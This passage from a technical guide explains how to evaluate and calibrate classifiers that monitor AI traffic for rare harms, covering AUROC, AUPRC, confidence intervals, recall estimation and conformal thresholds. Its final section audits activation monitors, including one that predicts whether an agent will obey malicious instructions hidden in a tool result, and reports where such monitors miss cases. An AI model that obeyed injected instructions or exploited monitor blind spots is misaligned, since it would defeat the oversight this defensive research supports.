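| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 50% | 0% |
| Recall at a 2% false positive rate | 50% | 100% |

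Which monitor is better depends on how it is used. If every flag goes to a human reviewer, 0.1% may be the highest rate the operator can handle, and B is useless at that rate. If the monitor is the first stage of a cascade, a rate of 2% may be fine, and B catches twice as many threats as A at that rate.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is therefore the most useful of these measures once the operator knows how many false alarms it can handle. Before that, developers usually want a single number for comparing models, and they disagree about which one to use.

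### The dispute over AUPRC

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the standard argument for AUPRC. It compares two test sets, one with 10 positives and 10 negatives, and one with 5 positives and 15 negatives. The classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% on both, so the results look identical on an ROC plot, but precision is 60% on the first set and 33% on the second. Readers who see only the ROC plot may not realise how many of the flags are wrong.

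This is still common advice, for example in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026).

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that this property is a strength. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 items, with positives making up 50%, 10% or 1% of the data. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same, while its AUPRC fell sharply as positives became rarer. Subtracting a random classifier's score from the AUPRC, or dividing the AUPRC by that score, did not remove the effect.

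The same thing happens to monitor B if the developers keep all ten threats but only 1% of the other texts. Its AUROC stays at 0.99, but its AUPRC rises from 0.05 to about 0.80. AUPRC therefore isn't comparable between datasets, or between categories, with different shares of positives. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, for example, part of the AUPRC gap between sexual content and self-harm may reflect how rare self-harm was in the test data.

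McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and argue that imbalance is no reason to prefer AUPRC at all. They show that the two measures differ in how they weight false alarms:

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-(1-b)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

Here *t* is the score of a randomly chosen true case, FPR(*t*) is the share of harmless texts that score above *t*, *q*(*t*) is the share of all texts that score above *t*, and *b* is the share of all texts that are true cases. Because *q* is tiny near the top of the ranking, dividing by it gives false alarms there much more weight.

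Suppose a test set contains a single threat. Moving it from second place to first raises the precision at that threat from 50% to 100%. Moving it from 1,001st place to 1,000th raises the precision by only about 0.0001 percentage points. AUROC rises by the same amount in both cases.

This can make AUPRC unfair to groups with few positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated a population of two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. They repeatedly made small random changes to the scores and kept the version with the highest AUROC or the highest AUPRC. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it within the 5% group and made it worse within the 1% group.

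On four real datasets, the effect was mild and the results were mixed when the groups had similar rates, but the effect grew as the difference in rates increased. In a harm monitor, the groups could be languages, or explicit and veiled threats. A team that always keeps the version with the highest AUPRC might keep improving its detection of explicit threats, which already rank near the top, while veiled threats stay near the bottom.

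McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main concern, and AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not an issue. They found 424 papers that recommend AUPRC for imbalanced data in general, 167 of them without citing a source.

Harm monitors don't fit neatly into either case. Missing a grave harm is a serious failure, but the operator still can't use a threshold that flags a tenth of all traffic. Most of the area that AUROC measures lies at false positive rates above 10%, which would mean over 100,000 false alarms per million harmless texts. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring only the part of the area below a chosen false positive rate. This partial AUROC distinguished classifiers that performed differently at the top of the ranking, and it didn't change with the share of positives. Their example limit of 10%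 is far too lenient for a rare harm, but a team could set it at 0.1%.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026), a method paper on training with scarce positives, rejects both measures. It aims to catch as many positives as possible while limiting the share of flags that are wrong. AUPRC instead measures how few flags can be wrong at a given level of recall. The closest simple alternative is recall at a fixed precision, such as the share of threats a monitor can catch if at least half of its flags must be correct.

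AUPRC is a reasonable metric for comparing versions of a monitor on the same test set, because it rewards the low false positive rates that rare categories require. The team should also report recall at one or two tolerable false positive rates and check important subgroups separately.

### Why exact-match scores look so low

Exact match was nearly perfect in the three-category example, where most texts were harmless, but it can be very low on harder tests with more labels. One such test, in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), requires each model to classify a text correctly under several policies at once.

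The first three columns of numbers below come from OpenAI. The last column is each model's calculated accuracy on a single policy, assuming the test used ten policies and the mistakes were independent.

| Model | Exact match | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat | Accuracy per policy, if ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% | 93.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% | 92.6% |
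| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 92.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 91.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% | 89.4% |

An exact-match score of 46% can therefore come from a model that is right more than nine times out of ten on each policy. With *K* independent policies and an accuracy of *a* on each, exact match is:

$$a^K,\qquad\text{for example}\quad 0.926^{10}\approx 0.46$$

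OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test used. If mistakes on different policies were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or 96% with twenty. But the mistakes are probably not independent, since one confusing text can easily cause several. In that case, accuracy on each policy is lower than the table suggests.

Exact match also magnifies small differences between models. Under the same assumption of ten policies, the Safety Reasoner's 5.9-point lead over the larger safeguard model corresponds to about one point per policy. On the 2022 set the two models scored about the same, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference. The exact-match test may be better at separating good models, but it is also a different task on different texts.

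None of these scores shows how well a model handles a rare harm. If 1% of the test texts violate a particular policy, a model that never reports the violation loses at most one percentage point of exact match.

### What public benchmarks leave out

Many public benchmarks, including all nine that Zaratiana and colleagues used for GLiGuard, test only whether a text is harmful, so they don't provide the missing scores for each category. On such a test, a model that labels a threat as fraud gets full credit. Choi and colleagues assigned 13 harm categories to the ExpGuard data, but they trained and tested their model only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

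The way developers assemble a benchmark can also make the categories look easier to separate than they are. Choi and colleagues had three language models choose a category for each text and kept a text only if at least two chose the same one. This removed 4.8% of the texts they had generated about finance, medicine and law. Some of the removed texts were probably bad examples, but others may have fitted several categories, and a multi-label monitor has to handle those too.

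OpenAI's moderation service also shows how much scores depend on a benchmark's definitions. In tests by Choi and colleagues, it had an F1 of 79.0 on OpenAI's own 2022 dataset, 12.1 on WildGuard's test prompts and 0.5 on the ExpGuard prompts. The low ExpGuard score is to be expected, because the service was designed for harms such as hate and self-harm, and the ExpGuard prompts involve things like disguising financial risks.

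The ExpGuard results illustrate the value of breaking a score down. ShieldGemma's F1 on prompts was 17.3 overall, but 2.4 in finance and 38.5 in medicine. These are subject areas rather than harm categories, and experts directly checked only the financial labels. Still, a bank that saw only the overall score would not know that ShieldGemma missed nearly every harmful financial prompt.

Stepanov and Smechov's tests of Opir come closer to what a multi-category monitor needs. They compared four guard models on 17 tasks that require the right category as well as the right verdict. Here are eight of the tasks and the average over all 17:

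| Dataset | GLiGuard | Opir, largest | Opir, multilingual | GLiNER Guard Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| WildGuard prompts | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Aegis | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's 2022 set | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| HarmBench responses | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
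| JailbreakBench behaviours | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Choosing the right category seems to be much harder than recognising harm. On Aegis prompts, the largest Opir model had a macro F1 of 0.93 for the safe/unsafe decision, compared with 0.63 for categories. On JailbreakBench, it scored 0.89 for safety and 0.42 on a separate task, identifying the broad category. The measures differ, so these gaps are only approximate.

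The table doesn't show which categories cause the trouble, because Stepanov and Smechov publish one score for each dataset, without separate scores for the categories or the number of positives in each. They call the score "macro accuracy" but don't define it, and they say their evaluation software reports F1 for multi-label tasks. The large differences between datasets may also depend more on how well the label lists match than on the models. On JailbreakBench behaviours, the multilingual Opir model scored almost three times as high as the larger Opir model, although it scored lower on most other tasks.

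Developers looking for results by category should also check whether a table measures how well a model detects each harm. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard lists 0.83 for threatening hate and 0.95 for sexual content involving minors, but these numbers are the share of test conversations in which the 120-billion-parameter model avoided unsafe output when used as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against.

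OpenAI's 2022 study does give AUPRC for all eight of its categories, although the self-harm score probably rests on only about five cases.

### How much 20 cases can show

Suppose a monitor catches 18 of the 20 threats in a test set. Its measured recall is 90%, but a slightly different set of threats could easily have given 80% or 95%. The simplest formula for a 95% interval gives 77% to 103%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With *n* cases, a measured recall of *r̂* and *z* = 1.96, it is:

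$$\frac{\hat r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 18 out of 20, this gives about 70% to 97%. The table below shows how the interval narrows with more cases, and how many random texts people would have to label to find that many cases if the category made up 0.03% of traffic.

| Cases caught | 95% interval for recall | Random texts to label |
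|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 67,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 333,000 |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 1,333,000 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Few teams can label a million texts to measure one category, so teams usually test on cases they found in other ways. This makes recall look too high if the monitor's own scores guided the search.

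Comparing two monitors on the same cases is somewhat easier, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. But a few disagreements are weak evidence. Suppose the old version of a monitor catches 18 of 20 threats and the new version catches all 20. If the versions were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same version half the time. For that probability to fall below 5%, the new version would have to catch six threats that the old one missed, and miss none that the old one caught.

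False positive rates are easier to measure because harmless texts are plentiful. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* harmless texts drawn at random from ordinary traffic, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under 0.015%, a team needs about 20,000 such texts with no false alarms.

### Estimating recall from a sample of traffic

To estimate recall in real traffic, a team can label some of the flagged texts and some of the unflagged ones, then scale up each result to the size of its group. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. Suppose a monitor has screened one million texts for a rare harm:

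| Group | Texts | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 998,000 | 5,000 | 1 | about 200 |

As in the estimates of lift, each labelled text has to count for all the texts it represents, which is four in the flagged group and about 200 in the other. With this scaling, the monitor caught an estimated 400 of 600 harmful texts, so its recall is about 67%. Without it, the team would count 100 harmful texts caught and one missed, for a recall of 99%.

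The estimate of 67% is very uncertain, because the estimated number of missed cases depends on a single text. Finding one harmful text in 5,000 is consistent with anywhere from about 5 to 1,100 missed cases among the 998,000, so recall could be anywhere from 26% to 99%.

The flagged group adds little to this uncertainty. Of the 500 flagged texts labelled, 100 were harmful, so the true number in the whole group is probably between 335 and 475. If the classifier missed exactly 200 cases, its recall would be between 63% and 70%. Labelling the other 1,500 flagged texts would therefore be a poor use of time.

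If the team had found no harmful texts among the 5,000, the estimated recall would have been 100%. But the classifier could still have missed more than 700 cases, which would put recall at about 35%. Reporting the estimate without the range can be badly misleading.

### Using scores to narrow the range

Missed cases are often concentrated just below the threshold, so it makes sense to sample that region more heavily. Suppose the team divides the unflagged texts into 18,000 with scores near the threshold and 980,000 with low scores, and labels 2,500 from each:

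| Group | Texts | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Just below the threshold | 18,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 180 |
| Low scores | 980,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

Each harmful text found just below the threshold now represents about seven texts instead of 200. That group contains an estimated 180 missed cases, with a range of about 120 to 265. If no low-scoring texts were harmful, recall would be about 69%, with a range of 60% to 77%.

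That last condition is the weak point. Even if a sample of 2,500 contains no harmful texts, there could still be up to about 1,400 among the 980,000, and with that many, recall would be only 20%. Sampling by score gives a precise count of the near misses, but it doesn't show that the low-scoring texts are harmless. Ruling out more than 100 missed cases among them by random sampling would require labeling about 36,000 texts and finding none harmful.

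A second classifier can reduce this work. The team could give a reasoning model a written policy and have it read 100,000 of the low-scoring texts. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 1,000 for people to check. If two of those are harmful and the model catches 80% of harmful texts, the whole low-scoring group contains about 25 harmful ones, with a range of roughly 3 to 90.

Recall is then about 66%, and it stays between about 53% and 76% even if both groups of missed cases are at the high or low end of their ranges at the same time. That range is much narrower than 26% to 99%, and getting it requires people to label about 4,000 texts instead of 5,500.

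The result depends on the assumption that the reasoning model catches 80% of the remaining cases. If both classifiers overlook veiled threats, neither the estimate nor its range will include them. The team should therefore keep labelling some low-scoring texts at random and combine the results over several months. A sample of 5,000 texts a month adds up to 60,000 in a year, although the traffic and the monitor may have changed by then.

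A few annotation mistakes in these samples can greatly distort estimated recall. If annotators wrongly mark five of 5,000 unflagged texts (0.1%) as harmful, the estimated number of missed cases rises by about 1,000. In the first example, that would lower estimated recall from 67% to 25%. A second person should therefore reread every unflagged text that an annotator marks as harmful.

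## Calibrating scores and setting thresholds

Every recall and false positive rate in the previous section applies to a particular threshold. To choose a threshold sensibly, a team has to know what the scores mean. A score of 0.9 for threatening hate often doesn't mean that 90% of texts with that score are threatening hate.

### Calibration for a single category

A category's scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of the harm in traffic. For a category *k* with label *y* and score *s*:

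$$P(y_k=1\mid s_k=s)=s$$

If a monitor is well calibrated, 20% of the texts that it scores 0.2 for self-harm will involve self-harm. Each category needs its own calibration check, because a monitor can be well calibrated for sexual content but poorly calibrated for threats.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts *N* texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its texts that are harmful:

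$$\text{ECE}_k=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share harmful}_m-\text{average score}_m\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of texts in a bin. Because the formula weights each bin by its size, ECE is almost always tiny for a rare category. Suppose a monitor scores one million texts for a harm with a base rate of 0.03%:

| Score | Texts | Average score | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 999,000 | 0.0001 | 100 (0.01%) |
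| 0.5 or more | 1,000 | 0.90 | 200 (20%) |

The high scores are wrong by 70 percentage points, but only one text in a thousand gets one, so the ECE is 0.07%. A monitor that scores every text zero has a lower ECE, 0.03%, although it detects no harmful texts.

It is more informative to compare the sum of the scores with the number of true cases among high-scoring texts only. In this example, the scores of the top 1,000 texts add up to 900, but only 200 of those texts are harmful.

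### How well guard models are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this question. It tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and measured how well each model's confidence in its own verdict matched its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. The study is now somewhat old, and it covers only the choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

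None of the nine models was well calibrated. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge), and Liu and colleagues note that an ECE above 10% is usually considered poor. Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong.

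Jailbreaks made calibration on prompts much worse. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr, though each group contained only a few dozen texts.

Liu and colleagues then tried three corrections that don't require retraining:

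- Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant *T*, which the team fits on labelled examples. With *T* = 2, a logit of 4 gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.98.
- Contextual calibration feeds the model an empty input, such as a single space, and rescales the probabilities so that this input comes out as 50% safe and 50% unsafe.
- Batch calibration does the same with the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts.

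The table shows average ECE in percent for some of the models:

| Guard model | Task | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| WildGuard | Responses | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
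| MD-Judge | Responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Contextual calibration helped most models on prompts, and temperature scaling usually worked better on responses. The gains were small, partly because the team fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to every other dataset. On WildGuard's test prompts, the XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while a temperature fitted on 100 examples from the target dataset lowered it to 16.4%.

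The two methods that need no labels are risky for a harm monitor. Llama Guard 3 gives an input of a single space a 90.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration shifts all its other verdicts towards "unsafe". This lowered its ECE from 7.6% to 4.1% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, but raised it from 13.9% to 28.3% on OpenAI's moderation set, where about a third are. Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so the method could easily worsen calibration even more there.

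Batch calibration has a similar problem. If the average "unsafe" probability in traffic is 1%, the method raises a text with exactly that probability to 50%. Liu and colleagues suspect that unbalanced test sets explain the method's weak results, and real traffic is more unbalanced than most datasets.

### Newer results

Some newer guard models are better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* that their model LLaDA-Guard has an ECE of 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard masks parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe". Its score is the difference between the two results. The score depends on the whole text, so a single alarming phrase has less influence.

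*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training that makes guard models more robust to changes in wording. On the BeaverTails benchmark, the training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of at least 23%.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of texts a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves no useful range for a threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

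Asking a general-purpose model for a probability causes a related difficulty, because the model may give many inputs the same score. In a test on phishing emails in *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression (which replaces scores with observed frequencies while keeping their order) can change the values of such scores, but neither can separate two emails with the same score. For both models, these methods led to exactly the same decisions as the uncorrected scores.

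### Correcting scores learned from enriched data

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives misleading scores if harmful texts were more common in its training data than they are in traffic. Bayes' rule provides a correction. If *a* is the share of positive examples in training, *b* is the base rate in traffic and *p* is the learned score, the corrected score *p′* satisfies:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b/(1-b)}{a/(1-a)}$$

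The odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose threatening hate makes up 0.67% of the training data but 0.03% of traffic. The correction multiplies a score's odds by the ratio of the category's odds in traffic to its odds in the training data. That ratio is 0.00030/0.00675, or about 0.044. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.044 and the corrected score is about 4%.

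The table shows the effect on other scores. In the last column, the developers also weighted the positive examples to count as much as all the negatives together, which makes the positives' effective share of the training data 50%.

| Learned score | Corrected, trained at 0.67% | Corrected, trained at an effective 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 0.3% |
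| 0.99 | 81% | 2.9% |

Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature. The team must instead add a constant to the logit (−3.1 for the middle column).

LLaDA-Guard's scores need the same correction, because Lek and colleagues convert them into probabilities by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A score of 5 means that the text is about 148 times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". Under their assumption, that score becomes a 99.3% probability that the text is unsafe. If only 0.03% of texts were unsafe, the probability would be about 4%.

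### Why active learning breaks the correction

The formula assumes that the harmful texts in the training data resemble the harmful texts that users write, and likewise for the harmless texts. This is true if a team takes a random sample of traffic, keeps all the harmful texts and discards a random 99% of the harmless ones. Active learning breaks this assumption because it selects harmless texts that look harmful.

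Suppose one million texts include 300 threats. Active learning labels all 1,000 texts that look threatening, and a random 1% of the rest:

| | In traffic | Threats in traffic | Labelled | Threats among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks threatening | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Does not | 999,000 | 100 (0.01%) | 9,990 | 1 (0.01%) |

Threats make up 1.8% of the labelled data, 61 times their share of traffic. A classifier that learns this data well still gives texts that look threatening a score of 0.20, which is already correct for traffic. The formula would reduce this score to 0.004, one-fiftieth of the correct value.

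The correction formula is right when developers select examples by their label. If they select texts only by appearance or score, a classifier that fits the data perfectly needs no correction. Most harm datasets mix the two methods and add generated texts, so no formula gives the right correction. The 0.67% figure comes from OpenAI's active-learning experiment, so the corrected score of 4% is an illustration and may well be too low for that classifier.

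The safer method is to recalibrate on texts from traffic. A random sample of 100,000 texts would contain about 30 threats, enough to fit a constant and perhaps a temperature. A weighted sample uses labels more efficiently. If 1,000 texts in a month score above 0.8, the team can label a random 200 of them. If 40 are threats, a text in that range has about a 20% chance of being a threat, with a 95% interval of 15% to 26%. When the team fits one curve to several score ranges, it has to weight the labelled texts as in the recall estimates.

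### Ways to choose a threshold

The simplest threshold is 0.5, which Zaratiana and colleagues used for GLiGuard. With calibrated scores, it minimises the total number of mistakes. That is the wrong goal for a rare harm, because it treats a missed threat and an unnecessary review as equally bad. With uncalibrated scores, the same threshold can produce very different error rates across categories. In one *Poly-Guard* (2025) test, the larger Llama Guard 3 model's false positive rate ranged from 0.8% to 20.3% depending on the category.

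Another common method is to choose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set. For rare categories, the result depends heavily on how many harmful texts the set contains. Suppose a team compares two thresholds:

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1, half the texts harmful | F1, 0.03% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| High threshold | 60% | 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.62 |

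A balanced validation set favours the low threshold, which would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million texts in traffic.

Using the true base rate doesn't always help. Lipton and colleagues showed in 2014 that the best F1 threshold for calibrated scores is half of the best F1 the classifier can achieve, so weaker classifiers get lower thresholds. A calibrated classifier that can't distinguish a category from other text gives every text the base rate, 0.03%, as its score. Flagging nothing gives an F1 of zero and flagging everything gives 0.0006, so maximizing F1 means flagging all the traffic. A team that tunes every category this way will get the most false alarms from the categories its monitor detects worst.

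Costs are a better basis. If a false alarm costs *c* and a missed case costs *m*, the monitor should flag a text when its calibrated score is above:

$$t=\frac{c}{c+m}$$

If missing a threat is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review, reviewers should see every text with a score above 2%. If a flag bans the user and a wrongful ban is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold should be 91%. One category can have several thresholds, each for a different action. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial moderation system that follows this principle by acting automatically only in the cases where the model is most confident.

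Kramár and colleagues also weighted errors, but they applied the weights to error rates instead of single mistakes. They gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and 5 to the share of attacks missed, so one percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten percentage points of recall. In a category with a base rate of 0.03%, that equates about 10,000 false alarms per million texts with 30 missed attacks. A team using these weights would therefore accept about 333 false alarms to catch one more attack, although the weights seem to favour harmless users heavily. That may be reasonable if a second classifier checks the flags, but the team should choose the ratio deliberately.

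With a fixed review budget, nobody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a harmful text than to flag a harmless one. If reviewers can read 300 texts a week, they get the 300 with the highest scores. This works even with uncalibrated scores, but the number of texts reviewed stays the same however much harm there is. In a week with 400 threats, reviewers would miss at least 100 even if the ranking were perfect. In a week with 50, at least 250 of the 300 texts would be harmless.

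In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model, so they propose using probes as a first filter that passes some texts to a language model. Their budget fixed the share of texts to pass on. Because the probe's scores were imperfectly calibrated, they chose the texts closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5. This made sense because half of their test texts were high-stakes. In real traffic, the text with the median score is almost certainly harmless, so a monitor for rare harms should pass on the highest-scoring texts.

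### How false alarms add up

False alarms add up across categories, so 14 categories with a false positive rate of 0.1% each can together flag up to 1.4% of harmless texts. The total is lower if some texts are falsely flagged in several categories. Keeping the total below 0.1% regardless of overlap would limit each category to about 0.007% if all had the same rate. The team could instead allow higher rates for the gravest harms and lower rates for the others.

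Repeated checks have the same effect. If a monitor checks a harmless conversation ten times and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

This assumes that the checks are independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without this assumption the chance could be anywhere from 5%, if all the false alarms fall in the same conversations, to 50%, if they never coincide.

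Checking each message in a 20-message conversation against 14 categories creates 280 chances of a false alarm. If each chance were 0.1% and independent of the others, about 24% of harmless conversations of this length would trigger at least one false alarm. The actual figure is likely to be lower because false alarms probably cluster. Someone writing a crime novel, for example, may trigger several. The team can't calculate the actual figure from the rate for single messages.

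A threshold works better when it is set for the unit the operator acts on. If one flag leads to a review of the whole conversation, the team should take the highest score from each harmless conversation and use those maximums to choose the threshold.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A false positive rate measured on a validation set is only an estimate, and the rate in use may be higher. Conformal methods choose the threshold from the ranks of scores in a separate calibration set, and guarantee that the error rate will, on average, be no higher than a chosen level. The guarantee holds however the scores are distributed, but the calibration texts and future texts must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter.

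Bista and colleagues used 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and set a limit of 1% on false alarms. Their method flags a new email if at most 19 of the 2,000 have a score at least as high. They compared this with choosing the threshold on ordinary validation data:

| Classifier | Validation threshold: recall | False positives | Conformal threshold: recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
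| BERT, trained for the task | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, average of three answers | 88.2% | 1.9% | 73.2% | 0.5% |

All the conformal thresholds stayed within the limit, but some lost a lot of recall. GPT-4o produced few distinct scores, so many emails tied, and a threshold has to include or exclude all tied emails together. Averaging three answers gave more distinct scores and recovered some of the lost recall. BERT, a small language model, produced 1,176 distinct scores and lost almost no recall. If 2% of emails were phishing, the conformal threshold would reduce BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

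Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of limiting the share of true labels that a multi-label classifier misses. A harm monitor needs a separate limit for each category. For a category with *n* known cases, the team chooses the highest threshold at which:

$$\frac{\text{cases missed}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 20 threats and a limit α of 10%, the threshold can miss at most one of them. With nine threats, it can't miss any, and with fewer than nine, the monitor would have to flag every text.

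The limit also has to cover the right quantity. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often an AI agent operating a phone carries out a harmful action without supervision. It averages this loss over all proposed actions, including harmless ones. A harm monitor that similarly limited missed threats to 1% of all texts could meet the limit by flagging nothing, since threats make up only 0.03% of texts.

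These guarantees hold on average over many possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a bad threshold. A certified threshold has a stronger guarantee, for example that 95% of calibration sets will produce a threshold within the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes both kinds and notes that the stronger one gives a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data.

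The minimum amount of data follows from the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for false positive rates. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* harmless cases. If more than 5% of harmless cases in traffic scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the *n* did would be less than 0.95ⁿ. For *n* = 59, this is 4.8%. For a limit α and 95% confidence, Gao gives the general formula:

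$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The table shows how many harmless cases each kind of guarantee requires:

| Limit on false alarms | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.015% | 6,666 | 19,971 |

The stronger guarantee requires independent cases, and 3,000 messages from 200 conversations are not independent. The case counts given are also bare minimums. With only 59 cases, one harmless text with an unusually high score can push the threshold so high that the monitor catches almost nothing. With 372 cases, the threshold can be set at the twelfth-highest score and still meet a 5% limit, so a few such texts affect it less.

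A certified threshold limits false alarms but says nothing about recall.

### An audit of activation monitors

Gao tested how useful such thresholds are in practice by auditing probes and related monitors on four tasks. None of the tasks is a harm category in the sense used here, but they also require catching bad cases with few false alarms.

The most difficult task used AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent receives a tool result with malicious instructions hidden in it. The monitor reads the model's activations just after this happens and predicts whether the agent will obey. The agent made ten attempts at each case. Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless calibration cases, with 95% confidence, and then applied them once to new cases. These were the main results:

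| Task and monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, probe and text | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Future refusals, probe and text | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
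| AgentDojo, last token and text | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |

The third monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. The other two AgentDojo monitors exceeded their 10% limit, with false alarms in 14 and 15 of 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The guarantee failed because the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

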